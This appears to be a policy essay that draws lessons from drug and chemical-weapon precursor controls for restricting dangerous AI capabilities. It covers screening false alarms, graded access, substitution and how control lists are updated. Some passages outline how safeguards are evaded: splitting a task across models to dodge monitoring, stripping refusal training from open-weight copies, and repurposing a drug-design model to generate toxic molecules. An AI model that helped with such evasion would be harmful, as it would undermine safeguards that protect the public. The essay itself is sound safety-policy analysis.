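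In the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a committee advising the US government separated two decisions that the weapons convention combines. It first ranked 28 explosive precursors by threat alone, using three equally weighted criteria: whether a chemical suited large bombs, small bombs or both; whether bombers had used it before; and whether it worked without other specific ingredients. Chemicals that met all three went into Group A, those that met two into Group B, and those that met one into Group C. The committee made one exception, moving a product with no record of use up to Group A because it expected the product to become a significant threat.

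Lawful use played no part in the ranking, and shops that supply farmers, pool owners and beauticians sell some of the listed chemicals. It entered when the committee compared ways of controlling retail sales. To limit disruption to commerce, the committee considered new restrictions only for private buyers. The National Academies' *Assessing Possible Control Strategies* (2018) compares a ban, a licence that buyers obtain after vetting, and a registry in which they sign and show identification. Some of the rankings were:

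| | Ban | Licence | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking malicious purchases | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Tracking suspicious behaviour | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Cost of administration | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
| Lawful sales and uses lost | Most | Middle | Fewest |
| Extra time spent on purchases | Least | Middle | Most |

A ban yields the least information because it leaves the fewest transactions to observe. A registry records more purchases than a licensing scheme, but the committee judged that a smaller number of records about vetted buyers would be more useful. It also considered a fourth option, adding training, outreach and reporting to the existing rules without any new restriction, but no option was best overall.

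The committee declined to turn its rankings into scores because it would have had to decide, for example, how much lost trade was worth one more blocked purchase. It also doubted that society would value every gain and loss equally. The weapons convention's guidelines don't settle that question either. Assessing danger separately from choosing controls at least makes the value judgement visible. AI developers could do the same by first publishing how dangerous they think a capability is and then explaining how lawful use affected the safeguards they chose.

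### What could replace tonnage for AI

Tonnage is a convenient measure because inspectors can check it, it applies to one chemical at a time, and weapons require a certain amount of material. AI capabilities can't be weighed, but the wording of the drug convention suggests what to measure instead.

The extent of lawful use could be measured by the number of people who rely on a capability. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than one billion and reports that people are more than twice as likely to have it complete a task or create something at work as outside work. But the user count covers the entire product, so it doesn't show how many people rely on any one capability, just as a chemical company's total output doesn't show how much of each chemical it makes.

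Estimates of how people use ChatGPT also depend heavily on the sample. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), 61.1% of conversations from a public collection are about work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, puts the work share in its Indian sample at 18.5% and attributes the low figure partly to the number of students. The work share can also change quickly. Non-work messages rose from about half of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, according to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, an essay by one of the researchers who measured the change. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding tool, so it probably undercounts the technical work that many AI safeguards would affect.

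Importance is harder to measure. One approach is to use wages to estimate the value of the work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) matches conversations to the occupations that normally do such tasks and finds that better-paid work tends to use more computing. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks process about 2.5 times as much text. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks process about a twentieth as much text. A short answer about a drug interaction may be worth more than a long marketing plan, and wages don't reflect the value of medical advice to someone who can't afford a doctor.

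Diversity is easier to estimate. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of traffic on the Claude website in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. Diversity affects the form of a control as well as the burden it imposes. A developer can license a profession if nearly all the lawful users of a capability work in it, but any licensing scheme will miss many users if they are scattered among students, hobbyists and small firms.

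Defensive use should be counted separately from other legitimate uses, because denying defenders a capability slows their work and can also make the harm itself more likely, for instance by leaving a software flaw unrepaired. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows defensive use even for Schedule 1 chemicals, which countries may produce in small amounts to test protective equipment and alarms. Usage studies typically sort conversations into work, personal use and coursework, so they do not distinguish defensive work from other work.

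Each of these measures would have to apply to a single capability. Anthropic reports that code and technical work account for about a sixth of the outputs from its chat products, but a developer deciding whether to restrict flaw-finding would need to know how much of that work involves finding flaws. Classifiers could in principle label conversations by the skills they require, but not before release, when a new capability has no users. Developers would usually have to decide on an early restriction at that stage, so they would have to forecast lawful use from earlier models or a limited trial, much as INCB has to predict the effect of a listing.

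### When a good screen flags mostly lawful users

Suppose one million lawful users and ten misusers have access to a capability. A developer installs an automatic screen that flags 99% of misusers and 1% of lawful users. On average, it flags 9.9 misusers and 10,000 lawful users, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a misuser.

This imbalance arises mainly because misusers are so rare. A screen that caught every misuser would catch only 0.1 more on average. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, but the screen would still flag a hundred lawful users for each misuser.

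False alarms can also be concentrated in one group of users, which the average doesn't show. If 20,000 of the million users are biologists and they receive half of the false alarms, the screen wrongly flags a quarter of the biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change helps most biologists, though virologists still have much the same problem.

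Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. The table compares three responses, using invented costs and success rates. It assumes that any misuser who gets through has some chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the lower of Karnofsky's two figures for a catastrophe.

| Response to a flag | Cost per lawful user flagged | Total cost | Misusers stopped | Worth the extra cost if each misuser's chance of causing the damage exceeds |
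|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the request and review it later | $1 | $10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Check identity, then allow | $10 | $100,000 | 5 | 1 in 440,000 |
| Refuse | $1,000 | $10 million | 10 | 1 in 5,000 |

The last column compares each response with the next milder one. Moving from identity checks to refusal costs another $9.9 million and stops five more misusers. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the move is worthwhile when each of those misusers has at least about a one in 5,000 chance of causing one.

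The chance might well be that high for a model that could guide someone through a whole weapons project. A person who gets help with only one step still has to complete the others, so the chance is lower and the case for a milder response is stronger. These figures leave out the value of defensive use, which would strengthen the case against refusal, and the possibility that society would pay more than the expected damage to avoid a catastrophe. Even so, under many other figures, a response that places little burden on lawful users can be worthwhile at a level of risk far too low to justify refusing them.

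### When milder controls work better than refusal

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it relies on different information. If it has the same error rates as the first screen and its errors are independent, it would clear all but 100 of the 10,000 lawful users flagged, while still catching 9.8 of the misusers on average. Running another filter on the same text would achieve much less, because a toxicologist's question that triggers one filter will probably trigger the other. An identity check uses information that isn't in the question, such as the person's employer and field of research.

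Identity checks work best when most lawful users have credentials and most misusers don't, but neither condition is guaranteed. The National Academies point out that the Oslo bomber posed as a commercial buyer before the attack. Real credentials don't prove good intentions either. Campbell (2026) reports that Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapons research. A developer that exempts vetted scientists from its filters therefore has reason to keep monitoring their requests.

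Logging is more useful when a harmful project takes many requests over days or weeks, because reviewers have time to notice a pattern and intervene. It is least useful when a single answer supplies what the person lacked. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical can be exempt from controls because a small quantity can do only limited damage, but a single piece of information can be enough to make a harmful project possible. A similar exemption for low use would be easier to defend for an AI capability whose danger comes from scale, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws.

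Graded access combines these measures. Anyone might use a capability in its basic form, identified users might use a stronger version, and vetted organisations might use the full version under monitoring. This suits capabilities whose uses range clearly from mild to dangerous. Refusal is still better when there are few lawful users, when one answer could do irreversible harm, or when a developer cannot reliably tell users apart. A developer that refuses a request still learns that someone made it.

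### Costs to research and the concentration of power

Surveys of existing users miss people who would have found a new use for a restricted item. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, argues that banning even chemicals with no established lawful use could harm research into emerging uses. It asks for simple research licences, or permission to proceed after notifying the authorities, and for an efficient way to move a substance to a milder category once lawful uses appear. An efficient way to ease restrictions is even more necessary for AI capabilities, because people find new uses for them quickly.

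Gating access can also concentrate power. A developer that restricts a capability usually keeps it for its own staff and decides which outsiders qualify. When OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, for example, it also decided whose software would benefit first. Large universities and companies can supply credentials, lawyers and a contact person for safety questions, but an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may be unable to, even if their work is just as valuable. Those who gain access can then increase their lead, and the developer may be reluctant to approve its critics or competitors.

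Evidence is mixed on whether chemical controls burden smaller firms more. In the Commission's public consultation, 28 of 46 respondents said the drug precursor rules put a heavier administrative burden on small and medium-sized firms. But in an earlier survey, smaller firms viewed the rules more favourably than large ones did. The National Academies add that some sellers will act on their own prejudices if they are allowed to turn away buyers they find suspicious.

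These objections are weakest when the alternative is to give everyone a capability that could help kill thousands of people, since the victims of an attack also lose their freedom. They are stronger for upstream capabilities, where the danger is less direct and the lawful uses are usually broader. They also affect who should control access. Chemical firms do not write the schedules of controlled chemicals or decide which of their competitors get a licence. An AI developer could move closer to that arrangement by publishing its conditions for access, answering applications by a deadline, and letting an outside body hear appeals.

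## What happens when users switch to a substitute

A control can place little burden on lawful users and still fail if the people it targets can get what they need elsewhere. The third premise of the case for restricting upstream capabilities is that people who lose access to one cannot easily replace it. Drug traffickers have been trying to replace controlled precursors for more than thirty years, and researchers have measured some of the results.

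### Substitutes for lawful and unlawful users

Article 12 of the 1988 drug convention, as Agencia Tributaria reprints it, requires INCB to consider the "possibility and ease of using alternate substances" both for lawful purposes and for illicit manufacture. A control on a solvent does little harm to a paint maker who can easily switch to another, but it also achieves little if traffickers can switch just as easily.

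| | Misusers struggle to replace it | Misusers replace it easily |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful users replace it easily** | Control is cheap and strong | Control is cheap but weak |
| **Lawful users struggle to replace it** | Control is strong but costly | Control is costly and weak |

The convention mentions how easily a chemical can be replaced, as well as whether it can be, because a substitute can exist and still be worse, more expensive or harder to find. It doesn't explain how to decide mixed cases, such as a chemical that both legal and illegal users would struggle to replace.

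Lawful users and traffickers often need different properties from a chemical, so a replacement that suits a paint maker may be useless to a trafficker. With AI, the same replacement often serves both lawful and malicious users. If a company restricts its model's help with biology, a rival's general-purpose model that lets biologists keep working may also help someone with bad intentions. A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by building a substitute for lawful users itself. For example, a service that searches for flaws only in software the customer owns would meet much of the defenders' need and be of little use to an attacker.

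### Designer and masked precursors

Traffickers also have substitutes made for them. INCB defines a designer precursor as a close chemical relative of a controlled precursor, made to avoid controls and usually without a recognised legitimate use. A masked precursor is a disguised form of a controlled precursor that is easy to convert back into it. Both work because control lists name particular substances, and traffickers can use an unlisted substance if it can be turned into what they need.

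INCB's *Precursors* (2025) shows how far substitution has gone. Between November 2023 and November 2024, governments reported 147 different chemicals in more than 500 incidents. Fewer than 15% of those chemicals, or at most 22, were under international control. Each chemical counts once in that percentage, regardless of how often it was reported or how much police seized. Some of the other 125 or more may be under national control.

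The European Commission has figures that compare, by weight, designer key precursors with traditional ones that have lawful uses. Key precursors supply the core molecule of a drug.

| Seized in the EU | Designer (tonnes) | Traditional (tonnes) | Designer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 59% |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 45% |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | 87% |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | 70% |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | 90% |

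The Commission also tracks one amphetamine precursor and its designer replacements. The EU scheduled the first replacement in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped sharply. Another appeared in 2018. Traffickers expected the EU to schedule it too and quickly moved on to a third. The EU scheduled both in 2020 and seizures of both fell, but the Commission says traffickers were already preparing the next set. Two other chemicals the EU scheduled in 2020 remained widely available, which the Commission attributes to the lack of international control over them at the time.

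Each listing therefore seems to have worked against the chemical it named, but seizures are a poor measure of whether it reduced the supply of amphetamine. Some governments have begun to list whole families of related chemicals, so that a small change to a molecule no longer puts it outside the controls.

### The limits of seizure data

INCB cautions that seizures generally reflect how active regulators and police were at the time. More seizures can mean more trafficking, better policing or a few lucky finds. Designer precursor seizures in the EU rose eightfold between 2021 and 2023, but drug production is unlikely to have risen that much.

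Seizures also cover a small and unknown part of the trade. In 2022, European authorities seized about 48 tonnes of key precursors for amphetamines and ecstasy. The Commission estimates that producers would have needed 198 to 379 tonnes just to supply EU users, and the EU probably makes far more of these drugs than it consumes. One Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands alone produced 614 tonnes of amphetamine in 2017, about five times what EU users took that year.

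Changes in definitions can also affect the figures. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that methamphetamine seizures tripled worldwide between 2014 and 2024, while the quantity of precursors intercepted fell by 85% and the number of laboratories dismantled fell by 94%. UNODC's explanations include larger factories, production moving to countries with weaker controls, and a narrower definition of a laboratory. Someone who saw only the precursor figures might conclude that the controls had nearly succeeded.

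A fall in seizures just after a listing is somewhat better evidence. Listing a chemical gives officers clearer powers to seize it, which should push seizures up, so a drop suggests that traffickers abandoned it. But it doesn't show whether they stopped making the drug or switched to another chemical. AI developers face the same difficulty when blocked requests fall after they add a filter, because some misusers may have stopped and others may have moved to a different model.

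### Whether precursor controls reduce drug use

Better evidence comes from prices, purity, hospital records and drug tests, which are closer to the harm. In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors by acting against a company that was diverting them. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. The paper found no evidence of a substantial reduction in property or violent crime.

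The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were approaching their earlier levels within eighteen months. This was probably one of the largest disruptions of a drug market in any rich country in decades, so it shows what a control can do at its best and how soon a flexible market can recover.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products out of customers' reach, and most also required identification. Because states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared changes in states that had adopted the rules with changes in states that had not yet adopted them. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and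 domestic production by about 25%. Workplace and hospital drug tests showed no significant change in consumption, and the price, adjusted for purity, did not rise.

Users carried on much as before, probably because imports from larger producers in Mexico replaced the output of the small laboratories, which the laws affected most. Communities still benefited from having fewer of these laboratories, which are dangerous and leave toxic waste. The workplace data ended in April 2006, too soon to cover a full year of the last states' laws, but the hospital data continued until the end of 2007.

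Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), reviewed 26 studies covering 37 interventions and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The two closures of companies that diverted chemicals were both effective, and so were five of the ten measures aimed at wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 aimed at retail sales were. Interventions failed mainly because the rules covered chemicals that producers weren't using, because they affected only small operations, or because suppliers found new sources and routes.

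In one study from the review, Freylejer and Orr estimate that US controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine domestically by 114 to 190%, and that imports offset 62 to 83% of the effect this would have had on the price. The price still rose by roughly 30 to 55%, depending on the distance from the Mexican border, which is hard to reconcile with the flat prices that Dobkin and colleagues found. In both studies, however, imports absorbed most of the shock.

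Similarly, when the Czech Republic tightened pharmacy sales in 2009, arrests and poisonings did not fall, apparently because organised groups bought the medicines in neighbouring countries with looser rules.

### Temporary and lasting effects

How long a control works seems to depend on how many alternatives producers have. According to Giommoni and colleagues, effects on methamphetamine typically lasted between four months and two years. Methamphetamine makers can change ingredients, methods and locations. Heroin and cocaine producers have fewer alternatives. The effects of a 1989 US law lasted two to five years for heroin and one to two years for cocaine.

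The most durable result came from controlling a substitute. The 1989 law covered potassium permanganate, one of the chemicals used to make cocaine. US production and exports of a direct substitute surged in the early 2000s, and regulators controlled it too in 2006. Cocaine prices doubled, past-year use fell by 32%, and researchers saw little or no recovery over the next five to eight years. A control on the original chemical had raised the price by 36%, so most of the benefit may have come from controlling the substitute.

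Regulators can also block an alternative before anyone uses it. A 2005 US rule on mixtures containing acetic anhydride had no measurable effect on heroin, probably because producers were using the pure chemical. The reviewers count the rule as ineffective but note that it might have removed a fallback. Measuring only changes in the market would miss this benefit, though a regulator could use the same argument to defend a rule that does nothing.

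These long-lasting effects need more confirmation. Most of the evidence for them comes from a team led by James K. Cunningham, whose twelve studies Giommoni has reviewed separately. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins called some of the findings "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". Nearly all of the 26 studies compare trends before and after a law, and seven had a high risk that something else affected the outcome. Giommoni and colleagues suggest a good test, which is to look for effects in other countries that get their cocaine from South America. If the 2006 rule disrupted production, it should have affected those markets too.

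A substitute can also be available but inferior. Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, in *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, studied whether restricting the two ingredients of the most potent methamphetamine led to weaker types, made from other ingredients, on the US market. The review reports a marked fall in the potent type after Mexico's 2005 controls, followed by a partial recovery in 2006. For a while, traffickers could keep selling the drug, but not at its former strength.

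### The fentanyl supply shock

None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most recent US overdose deaths. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) offers the first strong evidence on fentanyl. Deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. The paper suggests that a major disruption of supply contributed to this fall, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

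In their data, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, the average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024, and the number of seizures fell by 37% from its peak. Users noticed as well. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, an earlier analysis of Reddit by Vangelov and Reuter, found the word "drought" in 18 of 13,682 threads (0.13%) on a fentanyl forum before July 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 (3.6%) over the following sixteen months.

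Americans mostly get finished fentanyl from Mexico, while Canadian producers import the precursors and make it themselves. Both supply chains rely on chemicals from China. Canadian deaths began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, a decline that a border crackdown or a conflict between Mexican cartels is unlikely to explain.

China's role does not fully fit the timing, because Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate on drug enforcement in November 2023, about four months after complaints of a drought began. The agreement may have prolonged the shortage, but something else must have started it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the war on drugs, adds that India and Myanmar also supply precursors and that producers can switch to different synthetic opioids. It cites a forthcoming commentary by Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who accept that a supply shock may have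 contributed to the fall in deaths. They argue that deaths were also returning to a long-term trend after the pandemic, which may have killed many of the people at greatest risk.

The length of the decline is also puzzling. The Partnership to End Addiction points out that the researchers cannot explain why traffickers haven't found new sources. *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives provisional figures of 69,973 deaths from all drugs in 2025, down from 81,313 in 2024. A shock that lasted from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 would have lasted longer than most of the methamphetamine disruptions. Either fentanyl precursors are unusually hard to replace, or other causes account for much of the decline. The study makes it more plausible that upstream control can save many lives, but it is weaker evidence that the effect lasts.

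### What could replace a restricted AI capability

Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute because anyone can download and run them. A developer can train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who run their own copy can remove that training, and nobody monitors what they ask. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best public closed models, and further behind the strongest unreleased models at leading laboratories.

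That lag is an average over many abilities, but a gate applies to only one. An open-weight model might match the best closed model at finding software flaws but be well behind it in biology. Before restricting a skill, a developer would need to test the best open-weight models on that skill. The premise holds for as long as those models are far behind, and fails if they have already caught up.

Rival services are easier to use than open-weight models and, for now, often more capable. A company that restricts a capability alone is like the Czech Republic, whose neighbours have looser rules. It loses customers to its rivals, and misusers can switch too. If the few companies with the strongest models all adopted the same restriction, only open-weight models and weaker services would remain as alternatives. A shared restriction would be most valuable when those alternatives are much less capable.

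Older tools count as substitutes because attackers managed without advanced AI for a long time. OpenAI's criteria use the tools of 2021 as a baseline, but how much a safeguard helps depends on what attackers can use instead today. A model that developers released freely two years ago may be good enough for some tasks, and each new release without safeguards improves the available substitutes.

For most people, human experts are a poor substitute for a restricted AI capability. Experts are scarce and expensive, they can refuse, and they may go to the police. A government or a rich criminal group can hire them anyway, so restricting a public AI service mainly affects individuals and small groups, much as limits on cold medicine mainly affected small methamphetamine laboratories.

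Substitution is less of a problem for gating weapons capabilities than it was for methamphetamine controls. When small laboratories closed, drug users bought from larger producers, so consumption hardly changed. If a lone attacker fails to make a weapon, no state laboratory will carry out the attack instead. Cybercrime is closer to the drug trade because criminals sell tools and services to one another, and a skilled group can supply many customers who could not have done the work themselves.

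A person might also divide a task into parts that each look harmless and take them to different models. Like a masked precursor, each request would conceal its purpose, and monitoring would be weaker because each company would see only a fragment. Companies could respond by sharing information about suspicious patterns, as governments do on INCB's incident platform, though they would have to protect the privacy of lawful users. But dividing a project well and reassembling the answers takes expertise, and for a novice that may be as hard as the restricted step.

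### The three-step example with a substitute

In the earlier three-step example, a capable model raises the chance of success at the third step from 0.1 to 0.5, while the chance at each of the first two stays at 0.5. A gate that removes this help cuts the chance of completing the whole project by 80%, but only if the person has no substitute for the model. The table shows how the cut shrinks as the best remaining substitute improves.

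| Best substitute for the gated model | Step 3 | Whole project | Cut due to the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.025 | 80% |
| An older tool | 0.2 | 0.05 | 60% |
| A weak ungated model | 0.3 | 0.075 | 40% |
| A good ungated model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% |
| An equally good ungated model | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0% |

If the gated model gives users a chance *q* of completing the step and the best substitute gives them a chance *s*, the gate cuts their chance of success by a fraction 1 − *s*/*q*. When that substitute is better than using no AI, the chance of success without AI doesn't affect the result. So a developer who compares people using its model with people using no AI, as in the experiments METR suggests, will overstate what a gate can achieve. The experiment needs a third group with access to everything except the gated model.

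Switching to the good ungated model cancels three quarters of the gate's effect. That happens to fall within the 62 to 83% that Freylejer and Orr estimated for methamphetamine imports, although the example's numbers are invented.

The calculation also assumes that everyone finds the best substitute. If half of the people find the good ungated model and the other half give up on AI, the average chance of success is 0.0625, and the gate has cut it by 50%. The word "ease" in the convention matters for AI because a model that requires expensive hardware and technical skill is a worse substitute than its test scores suggest, at least until someone offers it as a simple service.

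### How much delay and cost are worth

Supporters of gating can accept most of this and reply that a temporary control can still be worthwhile. Giommoni and colleagues argue that drug markets always adjust eventually, but that even a temporary disruption can prevent substantial harm. If a shortage cut fentanyl deaths by a third from their peak for one year, about 25,000 fewer people would die.

The reply is strongest for harms that accumulate day by day, such as overdoses. A death that a shortage prevents this month doesn't automatically happen next month, when the supply recovers. The reply is weaker for attacks, because an attacker may be able to wait until the supply recovers.

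Suppose 40 people a year attempt the three-step project. On average, five succeed if the capable model is freely available, and one succeeds if there is a gate and no substitute. If an equally good open-weight model arrives after six months, the gate prevents two successes in that time and none afterwards. It would prevent one if the lag were three months, and four if it were a year. But if everyone whom the gate stops tries again once the open-weight model appears, the gate may only have delayed those successes.

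Delay has more lasting value if defenders use it. Suppose they spend the six months making the third step harder, so that even with the best model the chance of completing it is 0.3 instead of 0.5. The chance of completing the whole project falls to 0.075, and three people a year succeed instead of five. That benefit lasts as long as the defences work, even after the substitute arrives. Defenders are most likely to manage this in cybersecurity, where engineers can repair a flaw in days or weeks, though many organisations install repairs slowly. Protection against biological weapons generally takes longer to build than an open-weight model takes to catch up. In either field, the gate has to leave defenders with access so that they can work during the delay.

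Making an attack more expensive or time-consuming can help even when it doesn't stop the project. People with little money or patience may drop out, and those who continue with a less reliable tool will make more mistakes, some of which may expose them. But the substitute may also be harder to monitor. When someone moves from a monitored service to a private copy of an open-weight model, the company can no longer record what they do.

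This changes the choice between refusal and milder controls. With the good ungated model available, refusal cuts the chance of success by 20%. Allowing the request and monitoring the user would work better if reviewers stopped more than one in five of the projects that would otherwise succeed. With no substitute, they would have to stop more than four in five. The comparison assumes that misusers stay with a service they may suspect is monitoring them, and many would leave. Still, the easier a capability is to replace, the less refusal achieves and the more a developer may gain from monitoring the user instead.

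## How control lists are updated

When traffickers switch to an unlisted chemical, whoever keeps the list has to decide whether to add it. The fourth premise of the case for restricting upstream AI capabilities is that these decisions can be made in time. Governments have changed the drug convention's tables about every two years since 2014. They first changed the chemical weapons treaty's schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

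### Adding a precursor to the drug tables

UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020) describes the steps under the 1988 convention:

1. A government that belongs to the convention, or INCB, notifies the UN Secretary-General and supplies the chemical's formula and supporting evidence.
2. The Secretary-General passes this on to the other governments, which can send comments and further information.
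3. INCB assesses the chemical and makes a recommendation.
4. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes. At least 36 of its 53 members, or two-thirds, have to be in favour.
5. The Secretary-General tells governments the result, and the change takes effect 180 days later.
6. During those 180 days, any government in the convention can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review. The council can confirm, alter or reverse the decision.

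The commission must accept INCB's findings on scientific matters but can weigh other factors itself. Since the 36 votes are a share of the whole membership, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 18 members can block a change by abstaining. Deleting a substance or moving it to the other table takes the same majority, so 18 members can also keep a chemical under control long after traffickers have stopped using it.

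Two older conventions allow provisional controls on a new drug while experts assess it. UNODC describes no such step for precursors, so international controls on them begin only at the end of the procedure.

The EU keeps its own, longer list and isn't much faster. The European Commission says it needs up to about a year to add a substance, partly because the European Parliament and national governments have two months to object. The EU's drugs agency assessed a group of nine precursors in 2025 (EUDA, 2026). The Commission published the rules controlling them in late April 2026, and the rules applied from 18 September.

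### The first change to the chemical weapons schedules

A single opposing vote can block an amendment to the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article XV provides a shorter route for technical changes to the annexes, including the schedules. A government sends its proposal to the head of the OPCW, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council of 41 member states must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends the change and no country objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the OPCW announces it. The process can take about a year. If any country objects, the decision goes to the annual conference of all member states.

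Governments first changed the schedules in this way after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy and his daughter in March 2018. The agent belonged to a group that no schedule covered. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of such chemicals to Schedule 1, and Russia then submitted its own proposal. In January 2019 the council recommended the joint proposal over Russia's objection but could not agree on the Russian one. Russia revised its text, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The four new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack.

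Without the objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect about eight months earlier. Even so, rival governments agreed to change the treaty while accusing one another over the attack that had prompted the change. Agreement was probably easier because the chemicals had almost no peaceful use, so no industry had much reason to resist.

### Four ways to cover something new

Using the Salisbury agent as a weapon was illegal throughout those 27 months, because the treaties can cover a chemical without naming it.

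| Method | Example | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name each item | Most entries in the drug tables | The named substance and, usually, its salts | Every substitute needs a new decision |
| List a family | The nerve agent families on Schedule 1 | Every chemical with a described structure | It can take in chemicals that nobody has studied |
| Define by purpose | The general purpose criterion | Any toxic chemical or precursor intended for a prohibited purpose | Someone has to prove the purpose |
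| Keep a watch list | INCB's surveillance list | Chemicals that traders should look out for | It creates no binding duties |

The general purpose criterion requires that a chemical be intended for a permitted purpose and that its types and quantities be consistent with that purpose. Inspectors can measure the quantity, and a laboratory that says it is calibrating instruments does not need a tonne of nerve agent. The criterion also covers chemicals that are on no schedule, such as chlorine. Waterworks everywhere use chlorine, but it is a chemical weapon when dropped on towns, as OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had done.

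Declarations and routine inspections depend mostly on the schedules rather than the criterion, so a government could stockpile an unlisted agent with less chance of detection, even though the stockpile would be just as illegal.

Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed how little a list of named chemicals can cover in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). Their company used an AI model to design possible medicines, and the model normally avoided toxic molecules. For a conference on threats from new technology, they had it look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known nerve agents and many new molecules, some of which the model predicted would be more toxic than the known agents.

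The researchers made none of these 40,000 molecules, and some may be impossible to make, too unstable to store or much less toxic than the model predicted. But no committee could assess and name candidates as fast as the experiment generated them. A family entry would cover those that share a listed structure, and the general purpose criterion would cover the rest if anyone made them for use as weapons.

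Watch lists are quicker to change because they need no treaty vote. INCB's surveillance list uses "extended definitions", which cover a chemical's common derivatives as well as the chemical itself (INCB, *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing*, 2025). In 2024 and 2025 INCB added precursors of nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids. It also runs a voluntary version of its system for notifying countries of shipments in advance, though this is used less than the main system. In 2024 the voluntary system tracked just over 700 shipments of chemicals outside the tables, which included more than 136,000 tonnes of chemicals, while the main system tracked nearly 28,000 shipments of listed ones.

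The EU has also tried a catch-all clause, which lets national authorities act on suspicious orders of unlisted chemicals. The European Commission concluded that it had not worked. Countries could choose whether to adopt the powers, and few did. Officials found it hard to gather enough evidence to justify stepping in, because the chemicals were unlisted. They could stop imports and exports, but the EU rules gave them no power to seize the shipments.

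### The decision of March 2024

Between 2014 and 2022 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs added ten precursors to the tables. In March 2024 it added 18 at a single session, most of them before any sign that traffickers were using them.

The change began with a 2022 resolution in which the commission called for more action against designer precursors. In November 2023, INCB finished assessing two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants (UN Information Service, 2023). The 16 fell into two series of closely related chemicals, mostly esters, a common type of chemical derivative. In one series, INCB (2023) found that traffickers frequently used an acid and its methyl ester. It recommended listing both and, "to prevent an instant shift", seven more esters of the same acid. The other series was seven esters of an acid already in Table I. INCB (2023) had been publishing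 information on one of these, the ethyl ester, since 2022.

Every member of the commission voted to list these esters, although the European Commission notes that nobody had ever detected most of them. The criterion in Article 12 is that a substance be "frequently used" in illicit manufacture, which an undetected substance can hardly meet. *The International Drug Control Conventions* (United Nations, 2024) gives the tables as of 3 December 2024, a little over a year after INCB's recommendation, and names the selected esters individually in two footnotes. The commission therefore listed several likely substitutes in advance, but not an open-ended family, so any relative that the footnotes omit is still outside the tables.

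One argument for acting early is that, if the treaty's wording requires governments to wait until a chemical is in frequent use, they can act only after it has helped to make a large quantity of drugs. Chemists can often predict which close relatives of a controlled precursor would serve the same purpose, and these esters had no known lawful use outside research. In an EU survey, 22 of 28 national authorities welcomed proactive listing, though they disagreed about how far it should go.

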